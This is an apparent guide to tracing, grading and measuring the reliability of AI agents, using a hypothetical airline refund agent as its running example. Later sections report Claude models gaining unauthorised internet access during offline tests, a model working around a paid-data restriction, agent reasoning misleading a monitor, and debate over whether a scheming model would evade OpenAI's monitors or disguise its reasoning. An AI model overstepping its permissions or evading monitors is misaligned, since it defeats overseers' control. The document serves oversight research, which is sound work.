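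The conventions for generative AI are in use but unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists their status as "Development", and a later OpenTelemetry notice, *Moved*, directs readers to a separate repository for the current text. That repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), a blog post from the software vendor TrueFoundry.

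Field names can therefore still change. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing recording software to keep sending the old names by default and offer the new ones as an option. The airline should still test an upgrade of its recording software before relying on it, because if a dashboard counts identity checks by a field name and that name changes, the count could fall to zero while the agent behaves exactly as before.

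Even so, a shared format already saves a lot of work. In October 2026, Anthropic began a public test of a feature that exports traces in OpenTelemetry's format to the monitoring tools developers already use (Smith, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). An airline that changes its model provider could keep its dashboards and compare the old agent with the new one. Scoring tools can use the same records. For example, the service described in Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* samples live traces about every ten minutes, scores them and adds the scores to the agent's dashboard.

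Someone still has to connect each agent framework to the format. This means finding the places in the code where steps can be recorded, matching them to the conventions, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that this takes substantial engineering time for each new framework. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

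The default settings may also leave out the information the airline most needs. Prompts and tool arguments can contain sensitive data, so the recording software in *Inside the LLM Call* omits them unless the developer chooses to record them. By default, it records only details such as model names, token counts and durations. The airline's trace would then show that the refund tool ran twice and that an identity check ran before the booking lookup, but not the refund amounts or whether the check succeeded. The team could store the full text, or add a few fields of its own, such as the refund amount and the result of the identity check. Those fields would be enough to check the identity rule and the refund limit, but someone would still need the text of the offer to judge consent.

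### Version stamps and the state of outside systems

When a failure becomes more common, the team will first want to know what changed. Each trace therefore needs to record the agent's version: the model, a hash of the prompt, the version of each tool, and settings such as temperature. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Changing one word of the prompt produces a different hash, so the team can store each prompt once and put only the hash in each trace.

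OpenTelemetry has fields for the agent's version, the temperature and the random seed, a number that makes repeated requests more likely to return the same result. It also has separate fields for the model the developer requested and the model that generated the response. In its examples, these are "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613". If a provider later assigns the general name to a newer model, only the second field will change.

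A stamp is most useful when two things change at once. Suppose the airline gives a new prompt to a random half of its sessions one morning, and the payment provider's service slows down at noon. In the afternoon, duplicate refunds rise from 2 to 9 per 1,000 refund sessions. Without stamps, the team would probably blame the new prompt and withdraw it. With stamps, it can calculate the rate for each prompt. If both rates are 9, the slower service is the likely cause. If the rate is still 2 for the old prompt but 16 for the new one, the average is also 9, but the cause is probably the combination, because the new prompt did no harm in the morning. The new prompt may tell the agent to retry quickly, for example, which matters only when the provider is slow.

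The team can work this out only if it also has a record of the outside systems. Durations and errors in the refund spans would show when the provider slowed down, but other changes would not appear there. If the airline revises its fare rules on Wednesday, a reviewer on Friday may conclude that a correct refund from Tuesday was $30 too high. The trace should therefore include the version of the fare rules and the state of the booking before and after the agent acted. These should come from the systems themselves where possible, because what a tool tells the agent may differ from what happened, as with the refund that timed out.

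No stamp covers everything that can affect an answer. For example, a customer of a hosted model normally can't record how busy the provider's server was.

### Sampling without distorting the rates

Busy services often keep only a sample of their traces. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* suggests considering this at 1,000 or more traces per second, and advises against it for services that produce tens of small traces per second or fewer. The airline has 10,000 sessions a day, or about one every nine seconds. Agent traces can be long, but storage alone would rarely justify discarding them. Scoring is a better reason to sample, because a second model costs money for every session it reads and a person can read only a few dozen a day. Privacy is another reason to keep only a sample, at least of the full text.

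The simplest method, head sampling, selects which traces to keep at the start of each session, for example by picking 5% at random. It cannot favour sessions that go wrong, because the selection happens before any errors occur. Tail sampling waits until most or all of a trace's spans are complete, so it can keep every trace that contains an error and a larger share of the traces from a newly deployed version. The system must hold all the traces in the meantime, which can take dozens or even hundreds of machines on very busy services.

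The airline's team should keep every trace with an error, every session with a high-risk action such as a refund or booking change, and a random sample of the rest. Keeping only the traces with errors would miss a skipped identity check, which produces no error because every tool the agent did call worked normally.

Suppose 1,000 of the day's 10,000 sessions contain a refund, a booking change or an error. The team scores all of these and a random 10% of the 9,000 routine sessions.

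| Group | Sessions | Scored | Violations found | Each counts for | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk or error | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Routine | 9,000 | 900 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,900 | 59 | | 140 |

Dividing the 59 violations by the 1,900 scored sessions gives 3.1%, more than double the best estimate of 1.4%, because high-risk sessions make up over half of the scored set but only a tenth of the day's work. To correct for this, the team weights each session by 1 divided by its chance of selection. A routine session with a 10% chance counts as ten sessions. The weighted total is 140 violations, which gives the 1.4% estimate. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repeated samples.

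Any single sample can still be off. All the sampling error here comes from the routine group, and the standard error is roughly the square root of 9 × 0.9 / 0.1², or 28 violations, so the true number is probably between about 85 and 195.

Unweighted rates are especially misleading when a team compares versions. If the team lowers the routine sample from 10% to 5% when it releases a new version, it will find about 4.5 violations in 450 routine sessions. The unweighted rate rises to 3.8% even if the agent behaves exactly as before. The weighted estimate stays at 140, because each sampled routine session now counts for 20.

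Weighting sampled sessions requires every session to have a known chance of selection above zero, and each trace should include that chance. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* defines a field for it and calls the weight an "adjusted count", so a trace from a 25% sample has an adjusted count of 4. The actual chance may differ from the one the team set. Google Cloud's monitor, for example, lets a team set both a percentage and a maximum number of samples per run. If 200 sessions occur in ten minutes, a 10% sample would contain 20, but a maximum of 10 reduces the actual rate to 5%. The team also needs to keep separate any sessions that staff picked because they looked suspicious, since their chance of selection is unknown.

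OpenTelemetry notes that in high-volume systems, a sample of 1% or less often represents the rest very accurately. This is true of common behaviour, such as average session length, but not of rare faults.

### What traces miss

A trace contains only the steps that pass through software set up to record them. Some companies record at a gateway, a server that passes requests on to the model. Boyu Wang points out that a gateway misses planning, document searches and tool calls that take place inside the application. People can also work outside the official systems. One participant in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe raised the problem of employees using AI tools on personal devices. At the airline, an employee might paste a complaint into a private chatbot account and copy the reply.

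The airline can find some of the gaps by comparing its traces with other records. Every refund the payment provider attributes to the agent should match a refund span in some trace. If a refund has no matching span, either the agent acted outside the logged system or the recording failed.

Sub-agents cause a related problem. The airline's agent might pass the fare calculation to a second agent on another company's servers. Unless it also passes on the trace's identifier, the second agent's spans will form a separate trace, and the airline's trace will show only that an answer of $140 came back. If a sub-agent's identity check is recorded in a separate trace, a rule applied to one trace at a time will report a violation that never happened. OpenTelemetry's context propagation sends the identifier with each request so that spans from both companies' servers join into one trace, but both companies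 have to support it. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring and cite work by Biswas, who notes that communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of all agents at the same instant.

Many models write out some reasoning before they act, and the trace can store that text too. The text may leave out whatever actually drove the action, so Red Hat's article overstates what its tracing tool does when it describes the tool as capturing "the model's internal reasoning". Suppose the agent skips an identity check and its written reasoning mentions that the customer is a frequent flyer. That detail may explain the skipped check, but the team should run the same case several times with and without it before accepting the explanation. The tool calls are better evidence of what the agent did than its written reasoning.

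### Personal data in the logs

The more a trace contains, the more it can reveal about the customer. The airline's traces could include names, dates of birth, travel plans and explanations such as a death in the family. OpenTelemetry warns that the fields for messages are likely to contain personal data. Removing names only partly protects the customer. Rao and colleagues cite Chan and others, who point out that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help someone identify a user. Rao and colleagues also cite a study of chatbot conversations in which software for detecting personal information mostly missed sensitive content such as sexually explicit stories.

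Participants in the NIST workshops saw a conflict between keeping systems open to review and protecting users' privacy. One asked whether reviewing system logs could make a system reliable, and "how do we do that in a privacy preserving manner?" Another said it was difficult to respect users' privacy while keeping the system transparent. A company may also be legally required to get a customer's consent before it shares logs that contain personal data with an outside investigator.

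Aggregated analysis is a partial answer. Rao and colleagues give the example of Clio, an Anthropic tool that reports patterns across many conversations without publishing the conversations. The airline could learn this way that complaints about refunds doubled after a release. But Clio's developers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail, and say that the tool cannot establish for certain what a user intended. The airline also couldn't learn from an aggregate which customer received $280 or whose booking a stranger opened.

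The airline will therefore need some individual records, though it can limit what they contain and who can read them. For the identity rule, the trace needs to include the result and time of the check, but not the date of birth. The team could keep such fields for a year to compare versions, delete the full text of routine sessions after a month, and let only a few reviewers open the text of a flagged session. But if someone discovers a new kind of failure in June, the team will have no text from routine sessions in March to search for earlier cases.

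## Scoring the records: rules, model graders and people

A trace shows what the agent did, and a grader determines whether that was acceptable. The grader can be a rule written in code, a second language model or a person. Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents recommends using code wherever possible, a model where grading needs more flexibility, and people mainly to check the other graders.

### Rules

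A rule checks the structured parts of a trace, such as the order of the tool calls, their arguments and their results. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same trace the same score. When it is wrong, an engineer can find the faulty line.

Rule-based scoring misses any fault that nobody wrote a rule for. Mohammadi (2026) measured this in *trajectory-judge*, using a simulated refund desk. A scripted agent handled every case correctly, and a program then inserted a single fault into copies of the runs, so the right verdict on each run was certain. Eight rules caught every fault of four kinds, including skipped eligibility checks and wrong refund amounts, with no false alarms on 100 correct runs. But they caught none of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. They also missed all 50 runs in which the agent added an invented promise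 to its reply, because no rule covered the reply.

Adding a stricter rule can cause the opposite error. When Mohammadi required the full sequence of tools, the new rule caught all 50 misdirected lookups, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real model that the other rules had accepted.

Exact matching can reject good work too. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a test of graders for web-browsing agents, compared the official rules of several benchmarks with expert judgement and found that the rules recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. One rule accepted only an exact match with "Acadia National Park". Anthropic describes a similar problem with CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. Among other faults, the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". After researchers fixed the faults and used a less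 restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%.

### Building a model grader

A model grader is a language model prompted with the policy, the trace and a written criterion. It reads ordinary text, so it can judge whether the agent explained a refusal clearly or promised something the policy does not allow. A false promise is a serious matter for the airline, as the Air Canada case shows.

For promises, the criterion might be "Fail the session if the agent told the customer to expect a refund, credit or service that the fare rules and tool results do not support." The prompt could ask the grader to quote the agent's sentence and the rule or result it conflicts with, then answer "pass", "fail" or "unknown". A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the record, and a reviewer can check a flagged session without reading all of it. A pass or fail is also easier to compare with human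 labels than a score out of ten. Anthropic suggests the "unknown" option to keep the grader from inventing an answer when the record lacks the information. It also suggests using a separate grader for each aspect of quality.

A model grader's accuracy depends heavily on what it is shown. Mohammadi gave a small language model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. On the four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the same runs just as often without the fault, so those rates don't show that it detected the faults. It also flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the correct runs.

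Even then, the grader rarely caught the invented promises, although they were in the text it had read. It flagged, eight times out of eight, an apology that offered a voucher, but it flagged the other three invented sentences only once in 42 runs. In one run, the agent said it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere else in the record. The grader went through all six steps and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. A stronger model might do better, but the airline should have a separate grader compare each promise with the evidence, and should test that grader on promises with varied wording.

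A verdict may also depend less on the written criterion than the criterion's author expects. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations by reversing the meaning of the criterion and leaving the conversation unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases with one model and 32.2% with another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, though the researchers checked the pairs by hand. The airline can run a similar test by reversing its own criterion for 50 sessions and counting how often the verdict flips.

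Model graders also take time. Mohammadi's step-by-step grader needed 10.4 seconds per run on one workstation. At that speed, grading a day's 10,000 sessions would take about 29 hours.

### Checking the grader against people

The airline's own experts know best what it would accept, but they are slow. If each expert read a few dozen sessions a day, the airline would need more than 200 of them to read everything. They also disagree. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 runs by phone agents as successes or failures, and two to four students labelled each run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time and settled the other cases by discussion. *iOSWorld* (2026), another benchmark for phone agents, compared a model grader with people on 128 runs and found 89% agreement. The two studies used different runs, so the comparison is rough,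 but a good model grader may disagree with a person about as often as a second person would.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, gives a sound procedure for checking a model grader against people. Three experts independently labelled 100 runs without seeing the grader's verdicts. They worked from the same material as the grader, including its instructions and a list of the database changes in each run. If the experts had known more than the grader, a disagreement might have arisen only because the grader lacked information.

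Overall agreement with experts is a poor measure of a grader when failures are rare. If one session in 1,000 contains a failure, a grader that passes every session will agree with the experts 99.9% of the time. The team therefore needs both the grader's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of acceptable runs it flags). Sensitivity alone can also mislead. One of Mohammadi's graders, an even smaller model, caught 99% of the faults by flagging 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one.

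Measuring sensitivity requires failed sessions, and a random sample of 400 sessions would contain none about two times in three. The team can insert faults into good sessions, as Mohammadi did, but these may be easier to spot than real ones. In a rerun, the step-by-step grader caught 44 of 50 inserted faults in which the agent stopped too early. When a real model controlled the agent, the grader caught only 6 of 13 failures of that general kind. The test set should therefore also include every real failure the airline has on file.

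### Criteria that change during labelling

People often revise their idea of a good answer while they are labelling. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners develop automatic checks for a language model that picked out well-known names in tweets. Two of them first required every item to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require this only of most items. Others added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another marked some outputs as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades.

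Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. The study was small, and its task was much simpler than judging an agent's trajectory, where graders probably have more room to change their minds.

The method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during a model's training as new outputs expose new weaknesses. Some of the added criteria called for evidence, and others penalised answers that listed too much. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a criterion's wording stays the same but its meaning shifts because the model learns to satisfy the wording rather than the intent. The survey proposes rescoring a fixed set of answers from time to time and checking how well the new scores correlate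 with the original ones, but it does not test this measure.

At the airline, a reviewer might decide after 30 sessions that "we'll see what we can do" does not count as a promise. Any earlier session that failed because of that phrase then has the wrong label. The team should expect such revisions in the first batch, settle the criterion's wording, relabel that batch and test the grader on new sessions. If the criterion changes again later, the team has to rescore the old agent version's traces before comparing them with the new version's.

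The grader can also change. Mohammadi reran the reply-only grader a few months later with the same model and instructions but a newer release of the software that runs the model. Its flags on the 100 correct runs fell from 33 to 23. The airline should record the grader's version with each score, as it records the agent's version with each trace.

### Why most flags for a rare failure are false

Suppose 10 of the day's 10,000 sessions contain a false promise, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It will flag 9 of the 10 real violations and about 100 of the other 9,990 sessions, so only about 8% of the 109 flags will be real.

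This happens because acceptable sessions outnumber violations by 999 to 1. If one session in ten contained a false promise, the same grader would produce 900 correct flags and 90 false alarms, so 91% of its flags would be correct. When violations are rare, small tests of a grader can also be misleading. Mohammadi's best grader had no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but its true false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 3.6%, which would mean 360 false alarms a day at the airline.

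The team can give the flagged sessions to a second grader. Suppose this one has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and its errors are independent of the first grader's.

| Grader | Sessions read | Real violations flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Second | 109 | 8.6 | 5 | 63% |

The second grader reads so little that it can be slow and expensive, such as a stronger model or a person. If used alone on all 10,000 sessions, it would raise about 500 false alarms. It cannot recover a violation that the first grader missed, so the first should be tuned to miss as few as possible, even if that means more false alarms.

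The calculation depends heavily on the graders' errors being independent. Suppose half of the first grader's 100 false alarms come from sessions in which a supervisor had approved a special credit in a system the trace doesn't cover. A second grader that reads the same trace will flag those 50 sessions again. About 53 false alarms remain, and only 14% of the flags are real. A person who can check the other system would clear those 50 sessions.

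A rule can sometimes narrow down the sessions before grading. Consent matters only in sessions where the agent changed something, so a rule can select those for the grader. If the day's 1,000 sessions with changes contain ten consent violations, a grader as accurate as the first one would correctly flag nine of them and raise about ten false alarms.

### Correcting a rate for the grader's errors

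Besides finding individual cases, the team wants to know how common a failure is. The first grader flags 1.09% of sessions, which is eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this kind of error in 1978, and researchers now apply it to model graders. It uses specificity, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. The flags consist of real failures that the grader catches and acceptable runs that it flags by mistake:

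flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the airline, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00089 / 0.89, which is 0.1%. But if the team believes the specificity is 99.1% when it is really 99.0%, the estimate doubles to 0.21%. If it believes the specificity is 98.9%, the estimate falls below zero.

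To measure a specificity of 99% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 9,900 acceptable sessions (0.99 × 0.01 / 0.001²), almost as many as the agent handles in a day. Even if the team knew the specificity exactly, the number of false alarms would vary by chance by about ten from day to day, which is as many as there are real violations.

For a failure this rare, the team would do better to have people confirm each flag that passes both stages. The two graders together catch 85.5% of violations (0.90 × 0.95), so the team can divide the number of confirmed cases by 0.855 to estimate the total. This calculation doesn't use the graders' specificity, but it still requires a good estimate of their sensitivity.

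The correction works better for common failures. Suppose the old version explains its decisions unclearly in 10% of sessions and the new one in 5%, and the grader catches 70% of these failures and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable sessions. It will flag 16% of the old version's sessions and 13% of the new version's. The measured improvement is therefore three points instead of five, because the grader's errors shrink every difference by a factor of sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.6. Applying the formula to the flagged rates recovers the true rates of 10% and 5%.

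*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in the human labels as well as in the scored runs. It also shows how to allocate a limited labelling budget. The team first labels a small pilot set, perhaps ten good runs and ten bad ones, to roughly estimate the grader's errors. It then labels more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. For the old version, the paper's formula gives a ratio of about six acceptable sessions to every failed one.

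*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from different reviews. GPT-5.4 judged whether the items in each pair were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The specificity is based on three errors in 94 pairs, so the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their intervals by resampling. They also had to assume that the grader's error rates were the same across the whole set.

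That assumption is risky when a team compares versions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of measuring a grader's errors on one model and reusing the figures for another. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. A weak grader has a small J, which magnifies every other error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise requires the grader to be better than random before the formula is used. On a set of biology questions, one of Fiedler's graders had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In the case study, sharing the figures between models once made the better model look worse, with apparently high confidence.

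The same thing could happen at the airline. Suppose the next version explains itself unclearly in only 8% of sessions, down from 10%, but writes longer replies, and the grader wrongly flags 14% of its acceptable sessions instead of 10%. The grader then flags 18.5% of the new version's sessions overall. The formula gives the correct 8% if the team uses error rates measured on the new version, but 14.1% if it uses those measured on the old one, and the team might then reject an improvement.

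Researchers differ over which correction to use. Lee and colleagues favour the Rogan–Gladen formula because it remains valid when the share of bad runs changes, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Fiedler got steadier results from weak graders with prediction-powered inference, which takes the failure rate in a human-labelled sample and adds the grader's flag rate on all runs minus its flag rate on that sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the formula with more efficient alternatives. Prediction-powered inference generally requires labelled runs from each model under comparison, which costs more. The extra labelling seems worthwhile for a release decision, because a new version can easily change the style of the agent's replies and with it the grader's errors. While a single version is in use, the team can reuse one set of labels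 for longer.

### Anthropic's search through 481 million transcripts

In 2026 Anthropic searched a far larger set of records for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to run without an internet connection. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

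The gap was in the selection of transcripts. A grader can flag only the records it is given, so a search's sensitivity is the share of relevant records it covers multiplied by the grader's sensitivity.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including logs from training and from sub-agents. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts (just under 2%) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

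Finding the four known incidents again is only weakly reassuring. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still catch all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that the January incident was not discovered until August, despite an effort that almost no other developer could match. Even at the second stage, a false-positive rate of 1% would have produced about 92,000 false alarms.

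The result also applies only to severe cases. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour, such as working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee.

Anthropic also used model graders to analyse the incidents and could not check every verdict by hand. It trusted comparisons between experimental conditions more than absolute rates from a single grader, because a constant bias matters less in a comparison. Fiedler's results suggest, however, that the bias cancels only if the grader makes the same errors under both conditions.

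### Graders that share the agent's faults

Anthropic found that an agent's stated reasoning had misled one of its monitors. The airline could guard against this by giving one grader only the messages, tool calls and results, without the agent's reasoning.

A more basic problem arises when the agent and the grader use the same model. If the model misreads a fare rule while serving a customer, it may misread it the same way while grading the session. Mohammadi's test with a real model used the same model for both roles, and the grader missed 7 of the 13 failures. In all seven, the agent only looked up the order, then sent a reply that sounded as if the issue had been resolved.

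Running the same grader several times helps little. Mohammadi took a majority vote of three verdicts per run, which tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases the grader failed to flag the run all three times. Flagging a run if the grader flagged it at least once raised the share of invented promises caught from 16% to 36%. But it also flagged 2% of correct runs, which would mean about 200 false alarms a day at the airline.

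A grader from another developer may miss different errors. On 32 runs by an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, *iOSWorld* found that a grader using Google's Gemini agreed with people slightly better than one from the agent's model family. The sample is too small to show how much difference the choice of grader makes.

OpenAI uses its most powerful models to monitor the coding agents that its staff use. Critics object that if the newest model began to scheme, it might not report a copy of itself. An OpenAI researcher who works on the monitoring agreed that this was a concern, but said that several monitors, some of them older models, check every trajectory the system covers, and that serious cases also go to people. The researcher still preferred the most powerful models as the main monitors, partly because most of the misbehaviour seen so far came from an obsession with completing the task.

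Using older models is a reasonable precaution because they are less likely to share a new fault, but they may fail to follow what a more capable agent is doing. The number of monitors matters less than how much their errors overlap, which a team can measure. Suppose the airline stages 200 false promises and each of two graders misses 20. If their errors are independent, they will both miss only about two of the promises. If both miss the same 15, the second grader adds little, and the team should look for a different kind of check.

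Staged mistakes do not show whether a monitor would catch an agent that was trying to avoid detection. Another critic raised this about OpenAI's system, noting that it had flagged everything employees had reported on their own but calling that a low bar. The researcher answered that an agent would first have to plan a way around the monitor, and that the monitor would probably detect this planning in the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI has made testing that assumption a high priority, including by trying to train models to disguise their reasoning.

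## Measures of reliability beyond the success rate

After scoring its test runs, the airline's team needs a few numbers to describe each version. The usual one is the mean success rate, the share of runs that pass, but two agents with the same rate can behave very differently.

### Two agents that succeed 80% of the time

Suppose the team tests two agents on 100 tasks. Agent A solves each task with probability 0.8, independently in each run. Agent B always solves the same 80 tasks and never solves the other 20.

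Running each task several times shows whether an agent succeeds consistently or only sometimes. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one run | 80% | 80% |
| pass@4 | 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8% | 80% |
| pass^4 | 0.8⁴ = 41% | 80% |

A programmer who can test code automatically might prefer agent A, because one of its four attempts will almost always work. An airline can't issue a refund four times and keep the best attempt, so pass^4 matters more to the airline. Agent B's failures are also easier to manage, because the team can find out which kinds of request it gets wrong and send those to people, whereas agent A could fail on any request.

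For forbidden actions, the measure that matters is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If a thief can talk the agent past the identity check in 5% of chats, opening 20 chats gives the thief a 64% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Real agents fall between A and B. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for agents that operate a computer, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks. In the standard setup, the agent fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs and two tasks in four of the five. It never fully solved the other six. Its pass@5 was 88% and its pass^5 was 84%, so it was close to agent B.

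Results on customer service work vary more. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, including booking changes and insurance claims, with 20 runs per task. The last column below shows the share of a model's successes that came from tasks it never failed, calculated by dividing the share of tasks it solved every time by its success rate.

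| Model | Success in one run | Success in all 20 runs | Successes from tasks it never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 80% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate, but GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many tasks every time.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents correctly decide when to proceed with a data analysis and when to stop. On 48 tasks where the agent should proceed, Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on pass@3 (47.9% vs. 41.7%) but lower on pass^3 (29.2% vs. 35.4%). Each gap is only three tasks, so chance could explain either one.

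A team that has run a task at least k times can estimate pass^k as the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no failures. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents that search for information, gives the example of eight successes in ten runs. Only one of the 45 possible sets of eight runs contains no failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row will be well served. That is too literal, because an agent with a true success rate of 80% would have a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of serving all eight well. The estimate is correct on average but varies widely for a single task. Nine successes in ten runs would give 20%, and ten would give 100%. The airline should therefore average the estimate over many tasks.

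### Twelve measures in four groups

Rabanser and colleagues studied how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess reliability, and derived twelve measures for agents. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Measure | Question for the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Does the same refund request always get the same result? |
| | Types of action | Does the agent use the same mix of tools each time? |
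| | Order of actions | Does it use them in the same order? |
| | Resources | Do the cost and time stay similar? |
| Robustness | Faults | Does it cope when a tool fails? |
| | Environment | Does it cope when the booking system changes its date format? |
| | Paraphrase | Does it cope when a customer words the request differently? |
| Predictability | Calibration | When it states 80% confidence, is it right 80% of the time? |
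| | Discrimination | Is it more confident when it is right than when it is wrong? |
| | Brier score | How far is its confidence from the actual results? |
| Safety | Compliance | How many runs break no rule? |
| | Harm | How serious are the violations? |

### Consistency

To measure outcome consistency, the team runs each task several times and calculates the share of successes, p. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the team averages the scores over all tasks. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that it passes half the time scores 0. At their true success rates, agent A scores 0.36 and agent B scores 1.

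A small number of runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is, because a few runs can agree by luck. With K runs per task, the expected score is the true score plus (1 − true score) / K. Agent A's true score is 0.36, so its expected score is about 0.49 with five runs and about 0.42 with ten. A team that tests the old version five times per task and the new one ten times could therefore see the score drop even if consistency hasn't changed. It should use the same number of runs for both versions, or remove the bias by calculating (K × score − 1) / (K − 1).

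The first version of this measure had a more serious fault. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's results page, the original formula gave a 0 to any task with mixed results, even one with four successes out of five. Several readers noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it in the final paper.

An agent can also score well on outcome consistency by failing consistently. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, a profile of one of the oldest models in the study, that agent completed only 20.5% of the airline tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.76. Outcome consistency is therefore meaningful only alongside the success rate.

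Trajectory consistency compares the steps of different runs. To compare the order of actions, Rabanser and colleagues count the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's. They divide this count by the length of the longer list, average over all pairs of runs and subtract the result from 1.

Suppose that in one run the airline's agent checks identity, looks up the booking and issues the refund. In another run it looks up the booking, checks identity and then issues the refund. Turning one list into the other takes two replacements out of three actions, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The measure for types of action compares only how often each tool appears, so it gives these two runs a 1, although the second run broke the identity rule. Neither measure checks which order is correct, so an agent that always looks up the booking first would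 score 1 on both.

For resources, the measure uses the standard deviation of a task's resource use divided by its mean. Rabanser and colleagues count only successful runs, so runs that fail early and use few resources do not distort the figure.

### Robustness

Each robustness measure is the agent's success rate under worse conditions divided by its success rate on the same tasks under normal conditions, capped at 1. If the agent passes 80% of the tasks normally and 72% when tools fail, its fault robustness is 0.9.

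In the fault test, each tool call has a 20% chance of triggering a fault, most often a timeout or a server error. Most models scored close to 1, but the test may be too easy. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about one fault in ten remains after all three retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent receives an error on about 2% of its calls.

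That test would also miss the airline's duplicate refund. In the pseudocode, a call that returns an error never runs, so the agent can always retry safely. At the airline, the dangerous timeout comes after the payment provider has sent the money. The team should test that case by letting the refund go through, returning a timeout to the agent, and counting how often the agent refunds the customer twice.

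For the paraphrase test, GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real people use. The models differed much more on this test. Many handled broken tools but failed when the same request was worded differently. The effect was larger on open-ended tasks, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to run a completely different search.

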